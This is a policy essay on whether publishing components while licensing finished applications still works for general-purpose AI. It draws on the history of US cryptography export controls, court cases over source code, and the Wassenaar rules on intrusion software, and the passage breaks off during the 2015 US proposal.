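# Open components, controlled applications: does the distinction survive general-purpose AI?

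## The assumption, and the conditions under which it holds

Governments and research institutions often restrict the finished products of a dangerous technology but leave the underlying science open. Anyone may print an encryption algorithm in a textbook, but a company needs a licence to export a jam-resistant military radio. The assumption is that publishing components is safe as long as someone controls the applications built from them. It has shaped export rules for cryptography, international controls on intrusion software (programs for breaking into computers undetected) and disputes over gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities). Officials now have to decide whether a freely downloadable AI model is more like a component or an application.

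US law contains both halves of the example. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department runs, do not cover unclassified software or technical knowledge that is "published", meaning open to the public with no limits on sharing it further. The text in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, includes library books, open conferences, public web pages and algorithms that researchers have sent to journals for publication. The department's guidance, BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*, gives free apps posted online as a common example. The radio falls under different rules, though much of the mathematics inside it may be in any university library. The US Munitions List, also in the eCFR, covers communications equipment that actively counters jamming, and gives SINCGARS, an American military radio system, as an example.

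A component is a general building block, such as an algorithm, a method or a tool, with many uses. An application is a working system or procedure built from components to do one particular thing. A gate is any point at which someone can refuse access. Export control is a gate because the law requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad or to foreign nationals. Private firms run gates too. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of laboratories that print DNA to order, which have to screen what customers ask for.

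Most components worth arguing about are dual-use. In European law, the term means items with both civil and military uses, according to the EU's official summary, EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*. The wider sense, which covers anything with both legitimate and harmful uses, fits AI better because some harmful uses, such as fraud, are not military.

An AI model's weights are the numbers learned in training that make it work, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash among the capable ones, most of which are Chinese. A hosted model runs on servers belonging to its developer or a partner, and users reach it only through an interface that those companies control. An agent framework is software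 that lets a model plan, call tools, read the results and continue until a task is done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaffolding" for much the same thing.

### Four conditions

Opening the components and gating the applications is a sound policy only if four things are true.

1. A rule can tell the component from the application.
2. Assembly is costly: turning available components into a working application takes skill, time and money that most would-be misusers lack.
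3. Someone controls access to the finished application and can refuse it.
4. The component does little harm alone.

The Munitions List's rule on programmable logic chips is a good example of the first condition. The list covers chips that have been programmed for a defence article, and a note exempts the same kind of chip when it is unprogrammed. The rule can distinguish the two because programming is a definite act that leaves a trace in the chip.

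Some firearm files leave almost no assembly work to do, and the exclusion for published information has an exception for them. A file for producing a gun, frame or receiver stays under control, even on a public website, if it is "ready for insertion" into a computer-controlled machine tool or a 3D printer. A metalworking manual may also be public, but it carries no such restriction, and it leaves the reader far more to do. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) calls this property "sufficiency". At one extreme, a publication contains everything a person needs to do the harm, while at the other, the reader must still bring a large investment and a good deal of complementary knowledge.

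Control over access also has to last. Shevlane compares access to a tool with a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building. The owner can cancel a keycard, but someone who has shared the information needed to build the tool cannot take it back and has little say in who receives it next.

The last condition overlaps with the cost of assembly, but it concerns what the component can do before anyone builds anything with it. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the case because there was no cheaper fix than replacing the locks. Licensing a finished application would have done little to help, because most of the danger came from the method itself.

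### What a gate is worth

A small cost model helps show how these conditions depend on each other. The model is this report's own simplification, but its arithmetic follows *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), which describes a method for mapping the ways to defeat a security system. Schneier takes the cost of the cheapest option when an attacker has alternatives, and adds the costs together when the attacker must complete several steps.

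Suppose a misuser wants some controlled application. One route is to get the finished thing past the gate, by theft, bribery or a front company, at a cost of G. The other is to obtain the components, at a cost of P, and assemble them, at a cost of A. The misuser takes the cheaper route and pays

C = min(G, P + A).

So the gate protects only up to P + A. Spending more on it beyond that point resembles what Schneier describes as planting one enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it. Publication brings P close to zero, so the gate then protects only up to about A.

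The numbers below are invented and stand for thousands of dollars.

| Situation | G | P | A | Misuser pays | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components secret, assembly hard | 500 | 100 | 2,000 | 500 | Past the gate |
| Components published, assembly hard | 500 | 0 | 2,000 | 500 | Past the gate |
| Components secret, assembly ten times cheaper | 500 | 100 | 200 | 300 | Assembly |
| Components published, assembly ten times cheaper | 500 | 0 | 200 | 200 | Assembly |

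The assumption holds while assembly is hard. The misuser pays 500 whether or not the component is published, so publication gives science the component without reducing security. Once A falls to 200, the misuser assembles the components instead of going through the gate, and a regulator who doubles G to 1,000 achieves nothing. Keeping the components secret would then add only 100 to the misuser's cost, leaving it below 500. In general, publication saves the misuser nothing when A is at least as large as G, and otherwise saves the smaller of P and G − A.

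The fall from 500 to 300 in the table happens without anyone publishing anything or amending a rule. A policy that was right when written can stop working because the price of skill changes elsewhere.

The model also helps with an argument made in nearly every dispute over publication, that one more release does no harm because the material is already out there. This amounts to claiming that P is already close to zero, and where that is true, withholding achieves nothing. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI models, treating the added risk of a release, usually called marginal risk, as minimal if the model merely replicates capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues object that small increments can compound over successive releases into a large total. Shevlane and Dafoe go further and would exclude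 "someone else will publish it soon" from the decision altogether, arguing that a researcher should ask what choice the whole field ought to make. This seems right where publishers act in sequence, since each finds P low partly because the previous one published.

Among other simplifications, the model has a single misuser, whereas A varies enormously between people. A well-funded state laboratory may be able to discover the component itself, while a complete novice could not use it even after reading it. Publication helps most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, among people who can apply the knowledge but not discover it. A tenfold fall in A therefore matters mainly for how many people it moves into that zone.

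It also leaves out defenders and time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes both, in a model where each group waits a random time before finding a substitute for a withheld AI model. At the baseline rates, a sophisticated adversary waits about 1.05 years on average and a typical defender about 1.43, so withholding delays defenders for longer. The capability that release adds for a group at a given date is the model's usefulness to that group multiplied by the chance that the group would still lack a substitute. After one year, assuming equal usefulness, this is roughly 39 per cent of the full value for the sophisticated adversary, 50 per cent for the defender and nearly 100 per cent for a casual misuser who has no other route. These rates are assumptions, and the ranking of policies is sensitive to them. Each of the four policies Commey compares, from controlled access to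 almost unrestricted release, ranks best for some of the inputs considered.

### Why people want components open

If publication sometimes helps people who misuse research, the case for it has to rest on what everyone else gains. Scientists need to check, reuse and extend each other's methods. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that do research, warns that broad suppression of dual-use capabilities could impede medicine and public health, and that too much secrecy hinders independent safety research. It recommends aiming controls at dangerous capabilities, users and actions rather than at whole fields of science, which is a current form of the old assumption.

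The security argument for publication is that defenders read it too. This argument is strongest for ordinary software flaws, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe accept this but caution against applying it to AI, since some harms cannot be patched. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) also gives reasons on both sides. Broad access may speed up the search for countermeasures, and restriction concentrates power, but for biological risks the balance between attack and defence may not favour openness.

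Another argument for open weights is competition. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as Bengio and colleagues note, so most of the world can build on such systems only if someone shares the weights. With the weights, a small developer can adapt a model to a minority language, or a hospital can keep patient records on its own machines. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group with a commercial stake, urged US lawmakers in December to preserve access to open weights and cited lower costs across industries, as Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*. The government has considered the argument too. In August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described a planned exemption from the voluntary federal review of advanced models.

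### Where general-purpose AI presses on the conditions

Older software usually did one kind of task. A general-purpose AI system can do many, which makes it hard to classify as a component or an application. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) calls AI dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) similarly said that people can adapt an open AI system to uses that nobody foresaw. Such a model is a component by the definition given earlier, because it has no single purpose. But it can also carry out a particular task when a user asks, as an application does, and the request, which corresponds to programming the chip, may be one typed sentence.

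General-purpose AI puts downward pressure on assembly cost because assembly is largely skilled work, which these systems can increasingly do. Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018 that AI would lower the cost of attacks, and so let more people carry them out, by taking over tasks that had needed human labour and expertise. Agent frameworks add to this pressure by chaining the separate steps of a job together. How far A has fallen has to be measured, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for writing code and for laboratory work.

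Control over access depends on how the developer releases the model. With a hosted model, the developer can monitor use, block users or withdraw a capability. Publishing the weights gives up that control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as spreading internationally and irreversibly, with safeguards that users can remove fairly easily. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls may still work at certain chokepoints, though the developer has lost control by then. The effect of restricting a hosted model also depends on what others publish. Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the cyber capabilities of leading open-weight models trail those of the best closed models by four to seven months. If that lag persists,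 the cost of obtaining a comparable cyber capability drops towards zero within months of a developer restricting access.

The fourth condition concerns harm from the component alone. An algorithm on a page does nothing until someone implements it, but model weights need only suitable hardware and some standard code. Microsoft researchers, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Shevlane uses this case to argue that selective disclosure has no "sweet spot" for dual-use technology, because some users could not get the chatbot to produce anything and the rest could find a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them the full chatbot. Little was at stake because the chatbot was weak. Bengio and colleagues allow that openness may well be worth the risk for models too limited to be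 dangerous. Whether the fourth condition holds therefore depends on how capable the model is, and so on when it was released.

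## Exempting what is published: export controls on cryptography

Until the end of 1996, US law classed most encryption software as a weapon. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) govern exports of everything on the Munitions List, which then included software able to keep information secret. Exporting an encryption program therefore required the same kind of licence as exporting a tank. The government wanted to protect its intelligence gathering, since the spread of strong encryption abroad would let foreign targets hide their messages from American eavesdroppers more easily.

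The same regulations exempted technical data (roughly, the know-how behind a weapon) in the "public domain", meaning information "which is published and which is generally accessible or available to the public". In 1978 an appeals court also read the controls on technical data narrowly to avoid a conflict with the First Amendment, and the State Department adopted that reading in 1984, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). The Commerce Department's exclusion for published information rests on the same principle.

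For most weapons the two rules never conflict, because a blueprint can't be used as a weapon. They can conflict for source code, which is the text of a program in a language people can read, because common software called a compiler turns that text into something a computer can run. The source code for a cipher is published information when it is printed in a book, but someone who has the same text on a disk may need only a few commands to turn it into a working cipher.

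### The book and the disk

In February 1994 Philip Karn, a software engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. Part Five of the book contains printed source code for several ciphers. The department answered within three weeks that the book was outside its jurisdiction, but added that this answer did not cover disks. A week later Karn asked about exporting a disk containing the code from Part Five. The department told him that the disk was a "defense article". He appealed twice within the department, lost the second appeal in June 1995, and sued that September.

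Karn argued that the code on the disk was as public as the code in the book. The government replied that the public-domain exemption covered only technical data, and that encryption software was not data about a munition because the list named it as a munition itself.

Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government in March 1996. Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the executive puts on the Munitions List, so he dismissed the challenge to the listing. On the constitutional claims, he assumed that the code was speech but found that the government was restricting it for what it could do, not for the ideas in it. He thought it rational to treat paper and disk differently because, as Karn himself conceded, encrypting something takes more time and effort if you start from the book.

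Karn also argued that one more copy made no difference when people abroad could already get the code from the book or the Internet. Richey refused to weigh this argument because the President had judged that the spread of encryption would harm the country, and a court would not second-guess him on foreign policy. The ruling therefore upheld the control without requiring proof that it worked. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back in *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997) because responsibility for encryption had by then moved to the Commerce Department. It did not reverse or vacate Richey's decision, and Lewis, the Commerce official who then classified the disk, cited that decision in defence of the new rules.

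Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) showed how much work it took to export source code on paper. Philip Zimmermann released this free email encryption program in 1991, copies spread abroad over the Internet, and the government investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's entire source code as a book. Zimmermann (1995) gave his reasons in *Author's preface to the book*: the State Department had already cleared Schneier's textbook, banning a book available in any library would be politically difficult, and readers could scan the pages back into a computer. He applied for the same clearance, but foreign booksellers apparently did not wait for it. *Reconstructing PGP 2.6.1 Sourcecode by Scanning and OCR'ing the MIT-Press Book* (1995), a message from the mathematics department at the University of Bremen, notes that the foreword warned that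 the book might not be exportable, but that international distributors seemed to ignore the warning.

In 1997 activists did the same with PGP 5.0, whose source code filled 12 volumes. More than 70 people across Europe spent over 1,000 hours scanning and correcting some 6,000 pages, according to an account quoted in Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008). Anyone in the world could then download the result.

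Richey had compared one person holding a book with one person holding a disk, but only the first group has to scan the book, and everyone after them gets the disk version free. The effort of assembly is a weak barrier wherever one person can do the work and share the product. The volunteers did the scanning only to stay within the law. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that a copy of the American release, presumably an illegal export, was already on a server in the Netherlands.

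### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had noticed a different weakness in the rules. The arms regulations covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. Hash functions have many harmless uses, such as checking files for errors, and plenty of them were public. Bernstein thought it absurd to control encryption but not hash functions when a programmer could easily build an encryption system out of a hash function. He wrote a program called Snuffle to demonstrate this. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the source code took up fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so Snuffle could not encrypt anything until someone supplied one.

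The State Department decided in 1992 that Snuffle was a munition. The decision appeared to cover Bernstein's academic paper as well, and the department cleared the paper only in 1995, after he had sued. It also told him that a commercial product incorporating Snuffle might fall outside its jurisdiction. The department was therefore claiming control over an incomplete component while allowing that it might not control the finished application, the reverse of the usual assumption.

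A district court sided with Bernstein in 1996 and held the arms regulations invalid as applied to encryption. At the end of that year the Clinton administration transferred non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. That department's regulations, the EAR, already excluded published software, which could have ended the dispute, but Commerce made an exception for encryption. Printed source code remained exempt, but the same code in electronic form needed a licence even if it was public, and posting it on the Internet counted as an export unless the poster took steps to keep foreigners out. Officials also reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. Hecker (2000), in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*, notes the official justification that the government controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any information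 in it.

The district court struck down the new rules too, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one. The majority compared source code to equations, because cryptographers use it to state ideas precisely and let colleagues test them. It therefore treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint, a rule that lets officials block speech before it happens. It also faulted the procedure, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, cases referred to the President had no deadline, and applicants who were refused a licence could not go to court. The majority rejected the government's argument that code loses protection because it also does something, but kept its holding narrow. It said that much software is not expressive, and it took no position on object code, the compiled form that a machine runs.

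Judge Nelson's dissent better describes how most people use encryption code. He saw source code as a tool for building an encryption machine, and thought the overwhelming majority of people who receive the code want to protect their messages and have no interest in reading it. His description and the majority's both seem accurate, but the judges disagree about which should settle the law. The same four pages of text contain both sides of the distinction between components and applications.

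The victory did not last as precedent, because in September 1999 the full Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government then relaxed the rules, and in April 2000 the court returned the case to the district judge (Brausch, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, 2016). Bernstein kept challenging the remaining rules. A government lawyer told the judge that officials would not enforce several parts of them, and in 2003 the judge dismissed the suit because Bernstein faced no concrete threat. In *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), Bernstein promised to return to court if the government changed its mind.

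Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he needed a licence for four of them. It also said he could export the first chapter of his textbook in print, but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled code. Junger lost in the district court, but the Sixth Circuit reversed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new, looser regulations. In an account reproduced in LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights*, Junger says he settled at that point to avoid risking the appellate victory.

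*Junger* is therefore the surviving ruling, and it is narrower than its reputation suggests. The Sixth Circuit said that courts should consider what code can do when weighing the government's interest, and that national security can outweigh free speech. It also said that the government must show that the harms are real and that its rule would reduce them. No court ever applied that test to the encryption controls. Both appeals courts also relied on the fact that people read source code, so it is uncertain how far their reasoning extends to object code or model weights.

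### Short keys and empty slots

Weak encryption was much easier to export. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper may have to try. The limit for mass-market software was 40 bits for much of the 1990s and then 56, the key length of the government's standard cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Hecker records that Netscape and Microsoft exported the 56-bit editions of their browsers under this provision after a technical review. Companies could also export stronger products if these gave officials a way to recover the keys.

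In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, showed how little protection a 56-bit key gave. For less than $250,000 it built a machine that tried about 90 billion keys a second and found a DES key in 56 hours. At that speed, searching every 56-bit key takes about nine days, and searching every 40-bit key takes about twelve seconds. The foundation published the machine's software and chip designs as a printed book, using the same exemption as Zimmermann. Two months later the White House announced a general relaxation of export controls on 56-bit products. This made sense from an eavesdropper's point of view, since the government was giving up control of a cipher it could presumably break.

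A limit on key length is useless if the customer can swap in a different cipher. This problem led to what is probably the clearest attempt in US law to regulate a harmless component because of what someone else might plug into it. An email program, for example, might contain no encryption, only a documented place where a separate encryption library can connect. Developers called this "crypto with a hole". Anyone abroad could add a strong library to such a program and have a secure email system.

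The control list covered encryption software and any software "specially designed" or modified for the use of encryption software. On Hecker's reading, a program written to call a standard cryptographic interface such as PKCS#11 therefore counted as encryption software, even if it contained no cipher. A program with a general-purpose plug-in system presumably did not, even if one of the available plug-ins encrypted data. The two programs might be equally useful to a foreign buyer, but their treatment depended on the purpose for which someone had designed the connection, and a developer could blur that purpose by making the connection more general.

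To comply, a company had to restrict access to the cryptography inside its product. The Commerce Department's *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000) explains that a "closed" interface does this with digital signatures or similar means, while an "open" one lets customers insert their own cryptography without the manufacturer's help. Software companies disliked the rule from the start. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Export licensing* records that several commenters on the 1996 transfer asked for looser treatment of cryptographic interfaces.

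The limits also depended on withholding source code, because anyone who has the source of a 56-bit program can lengthen the key and recompile. Hecker concluded that at the end of 1999 there was essentially no legal way to export encryption source code electronically, because the exceptions were written for compiled products and officials would rarely grant a licence.

### The 2000 liberalisation and today's rules

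New regulations in January 2000 removed most of these controls. Anyone could post publicly available encryption source code on the Internet without a review if they notified the government by the time they posted it and did not charge royalties on products made from it. They did not have to screen who downloaded it. They still needed a licence to email the same code to someone in Sudan, although the recipient could download it from the public page.

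The rules also created a "retail" category for widely sold commercial encryption products. After a review, firms could export these products, regardless of key length, to almost any customer outside the embargoed countries. The department explained that with so many channels of distribution, controlling who the end user might be was "impossible, in practical terms", which amounted to an admission that the third condition had failed. In October 2000 a further rule, published in the Federal Register (2000), ended the 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

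Export controls on open cryptographic interfaces, which let users plug a cipher into an otherwise harmless program, were among the last to be lifted. Under the October rules a company could ship a product with such an interface to those favoured countries, but it still needed a licence to send one to, say, Brazil. Meanwhile, anyone could post the full source code of a strong cipher for Brazilians to download, so the rules were stricter for the program than for the cipher that could be plugged into it.

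Encryption remains on the Commerce Control List today. Entries 5A002, 5D002 and 5E002 cover hardware, software and technology, and they still use 56 bits as the threshold for ciphers of the DES type, in which the same key locks and unlocks a message. Being on the list now demands much less of an exporter:

- Section 742.15(b) of the EAR puts publicly available encryption source code outside the regulations. Since the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021), publishers need to notify the government only about "non-standard" cryptography, broadly meaning methods that are proprietary or that no recognised standards body has adopted.
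- Section 740.17, known as License Exception ENC, allows companies to export most commercial encryption products without an individual licence. Some products first need a formal classification, and those with an open cryptographic interface still have terms of their own.
- Embargoed destinations generally still require a licence.

Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the successor to the Bureau of Export Administration, adds that a product does not count as publicly available merely because it incorporates or calls open-source code. A company that makes such a product has created a new item and must assess it as a whole. American law on cryptography has thus ended up close to its original assumption, though most products can now be exported easily.

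### What the delay bought, and what it cost

Export controls on cryptography are usually seen as futile, and for anyone determined to have strong encryption, they were. PGP was circulating abroad years before the rules changed, and Zimmermann (2001) thinks that the customs investigation helped to make it popular. A foreign intelligence service or a careful criminal lost little if an American export licence was never granted.

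The controls had more effect on people who used whatever software came with their computer. The founder of C2Net, a software company that moved its development offshore to escape the rules, recalled that most other firms chose to sell "broken products" to overseas customers. For several years, ordinary browsers outside North America came with encryption that a well-funded agency could break at will. An agency that collects messages in bulk gains a good deal from weak defaults, even if its most careful targets avoid them. Richey made a related point in *Karn*, writing that without the restriction, foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products to choose from.

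The value of the delay is hard to judge from outside because the amount of intelligence it produced is not public. Financial Cryptography calls the outcome a strategic victory for the US government because security remained poor after the controls ended. That seems too strong. A simpler explanation for the poor security, offered by a commenter on the post, is that good encryption is hard to build into products that people can use without thinking about it.

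The harms of the controls are easier to see than the benefits. Developers moved work abroad, researchers spent years in court over a few pages of code, and customers outside the United States got weaker protection for their email and credit cards. Some of the weak ciphers designed to comply with the rules stayed in use after the rules ended.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. Web servers in the 1990s had needed an "export-grade" mode for foreign browsers. This mode used 512-bit keys for RSA, a common method of setting up a secure connection. (RSA keys must be much longer than DES keys to be equally strong.) Many servers still supported it in 2015. An attacker between a browser and a server could alter the opening messages so that the server offered a weak key, and browsers with a particular bug accepted it. Breaking the key took a few hours and about $100 of rented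 computing. Many servers kept reusing their key, so breaking it once could expose many connections.

Logjam followed in May. It forced connections that used Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing keys, down to export-grade strength. It exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so correctly written browsers were vulnerable too. Many servers shared the same 512-bit prime number, which let attackers do most of the computing in advance. After about a week of preparation for one prime, they could break individual connections in around a minute. Roughly 8 per cent of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable when the researchers announced the attack.

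The export rules were only partly to blame for this. They had stopped requiring weak ciphers fifteen years earlier, but software makers and site operators had left the old mode switched on. Still, both attacks, in the form they took, depended on a deliberately weak mode that vendors had built so they could export their products. Some of the victims would have been Americans, whom the controls were supposed to make safer.

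The controls did serious harm because encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit panel listed the phone calls, emails and card payments that were open to interception, and suggested that the public, as well as the scientists, had an interest in encryption. The government feared losing its ability to read other people's messages. By contrast, most people are no worse off without a program for breaking into computers or a method for making a pathogen more dangerous, although security testers and vaccine researchers may be. A few years of delay would therefore harm the public less in these cases, and could do more good.

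That makes cryptography a poor argument against controlling offensive capabilities, but it offers little support for such controls either. To the extent that the encryption controls worked, they worked on the many people who never changed a default setting. They failed against the few who looked for something stronger, and a control on an attack tool has to stop people like them.

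## Defining the dangerous product: the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

In December 2013, 41 governments agreed through the Wassenaar Arrangement to add some hacking tools to the list of goods that need an export licence. The Arrangement is a voluntary group that has kept common lists of weapons and dual-use goods since 1996. Its members change the lists by consensus, and each decides how to write the changes into its own law. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) note in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that no member can veto another's sale or formally review it in advance, as was possible in the Cold War body that Wassenaar replaced. Russia belongs to the group, but China and Israel do not.

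The Arab Spring revealed that Western firms were selling repressive governments tools to spy on dissidents. In *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, Hinck (2018) recounts that human rights groups sued a French company over equipment it had supplied to Libya, and that Privacy International, a British campaign group, pressed its government to use existing law against such sales. Reporters and privacy groups found that one product, FinFisher, which takes over computers and phones, was being used against dissidents in Bahrain. The control list had no entry for spyware at the time, but according to Export Law Blog, the British government told FinFisher's maker, Gamma International, that it needed a licence because the software used cryptography.

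The old entry covered FinFisher more or less by accident, because FinFisher, like banking apps, used cryptography. France and Britain proposed new entries written specifically for surveillance products (Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin, 2019, *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*), and the Wassenaar group adopted them in 2013. One entry covered systems that search and map the traffic of a whole national network, and it drew few complaints. The entries on "intrusion software" started a dispute that kept both sets of controls out of American law for eight years.

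### A definition in two steps

The 2013 text counts a program as intrusion software if it meets two tests. The program must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's built-in protections. It must also either extract or change data, or alter another program's normal execution to run instructions from outside. The text excludes a few kinds of tool by name, including debuggers and copy-protection software.

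No entry on the list requires a licence for intrusion software itself. The main entries cover what surrounds it:

- 4.A.5: systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software.
- 4.D.4: software specially designed or modified to do the same.
- 4.E.1.c: "technology", meaning technical know-how, for developing intrusion software.

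Negotiators intended this arrangement to control the application and leave its components free. *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* reports that officials who had worked on the text told Privacy International that a licence requirement for malware itself would have stopped researchers and antivirus companies from sending each other samples. Negotiators also told Just Security, a law and policy forum, that they wanted to reach large commercial systems such as FinFisher, which need many people and a lot of supporting software to run.

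Leaked catalogues and manuals from two spyware companies, FinFisher and the Italian firm Hacking Team, let outsiders check how the text applied to real products. In *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, a defence of the controls, Anderson sorted FinFisher's range roughly as follows.

| Product | What it does | Licence needed under the 2013 text? |
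|---|---|---|
| FinSpy | Runs hidden on the target's device | No: it is intrusion software |
| FinSpy Agent | Gives the operator a control panel | Yes, under 4.D.4 |
| FinSpy Master | Collects data from infected devices | Yes, under 4.D.4 |
| FinFly Web | Delivers FinSpy through fake websites | Yes, under 4.D.4 |
| FinFly ISP | Delivers FinSpy from inside an internet provider's network | Yes, under 4.A.5 |

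A police agency could do little with FinSpy alone, so it made some sense to require a licence for the operator's control panel but not for the program on the victim's phone. Anderson describes a 2010 deal to equip an agency in Oman that included 45 billable days of network analysis, installation and training by a partner company. FinFisher charged at least €1,170 for each target, while BlackShades, a spyware program sold openly to the public, cost $40 for unlimited use. Customers also depended on the vendor for updates, so the vendor could track where its system was and who was using it. For this kind of product, assembly was expensive and the seller controlled access, which are two of the conditions a gate needs.

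Entry 4.E.1.c does not fit the scheme because it controls the know-how for making intrusion software but not the software itself. It caused much of the trouble that followed.

### One testing tool, two editions

Penetration testers break into a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Many use Metasploit, a toolkit from the security company Rapid7 that has a free open-source version and commercial versions.

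Suppose a tester has an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a flaw, and it gets past the target's protections and makes the machine run the tester's instructions. The exploit meets the definition of intrusion software, so it needs no licence. Metasploit can produce exploits like this, send them to the target and communicate with whatever they leave running there. Those functions are the ones listed in 4.D.4, and it would be hard to argue that nobody specially designed the toolkit for them. (An AI agent framework built for attacks raises the same question.)

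Metasploit is outside the controls only because Wassenaar's General Software Note exempts software that anyone can obtain without restriction and install without much help from the seller. Anderson lists it as exempt on these grounds. The 2015 US plan withdrew the equivalent US exemption for items covered by the intrusion software controls. Rapid7's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2015) concluded that the company's commercial versions of Metasploit would need an export licence for every country except Canada, and that the open-source version would remain exempt.

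An employee flying abroad with the commercial version on a laptop would have needed a licence, as would an American company sending it to its own overseas offices. Anyone, including criminals, could have downloaded the free version. Karn's book and disk had also been split into an unrestricted version and a restricted one, but here the unrestricted version already worked.

### An objection from computer scientists

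In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions … Put Security Research and Defense at Risk*, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) object that the definition describes techniques that ordinary software also depends on. Antivirus products, remote management tools and operating systems all divert programs from their normal course. Detours, a popular Microsoft library, is built to do this, and engineers use it to patch, monitor and debug software. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by changing the operating system's normal course.

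In their view, the two-step structure makes the problem worse. Software engineering advances mainly through automation, and the text controls the tools that automate making and delivering anything that counts as intrusion software. Researchers may share a malware sample, but the controls cover the tools they increasingly need to share, which find flaws and generate exploits automatically and so help them decide which flaws to fix first.

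The drafters had partly answered this before the article appeared, telling Privacy International that the controls cover an item only if it was specially designed to create, deliver or instruct intrusion software. They said that potential usefulness for that purpose was not enough, so vulnerability reports, phone-jailbreaking software and exploits would not be controlled. Privacy International added that most countries had no definition of "specially designed", and that the phrase had already confused exporters. Anderson later said that BlackICE and antivirus products fall outside the definition of intrusion software.

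The drafters seem to have the better argument about Detours. The library diverts programs, but it is intrusion software only if Microsoft also designed it to escape monitoring or defeat protections, and engineers don't use it for that. The objection is much harder to answer for penetration testing and automatic exploit generation, where the purpose is to defeat protections. The phrase "specially designed" doesn't help there because a legitimate tool and a malicious one can have the same design. Just Security doubted that there is a real difference between a security auditor's rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence) and the tool she uses to install it.

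British officials had similar difficulty when they issued guidance in 2015. According to iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls*, they said that research explaining how to run outside instructions on a machine would probably escape control only if the instructions did nothing but open the calculator. Researchers often open the calculator to show, without causing harm, that an exploit works. Tom Cross, an executive at a security start-up, replied that an exploit that opens the calculator already runs outside instructions, and that no clear line separates it from a malicious one.

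Bratus and colleagues wanted to control "exfiltration software" instead, which they defined roughly as software designed to send out data that it did not create, without informed permission from the data's creator or from the computer's user or administrator. This is closer to what is wrong with spyware, since a government learns nothing from hacking a phone unless the phone sends data back. But the same program can run with or without permission. A technician might use a remote-support tool to copy files with the owner's consent, while a stalker might use the same tool to copy them secretly. A regulator applying this definition would therefore soon be asking about users as well as software.

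### The American proposal and the retreat

European Union members adopted the 2013 text almost automatically, effective at the end of 2014. The United States drafts its own version of each Wassenaar change. In May 2015 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), for comment. This draft was stricter than the British rules, which kept the exemption for mass-market software.

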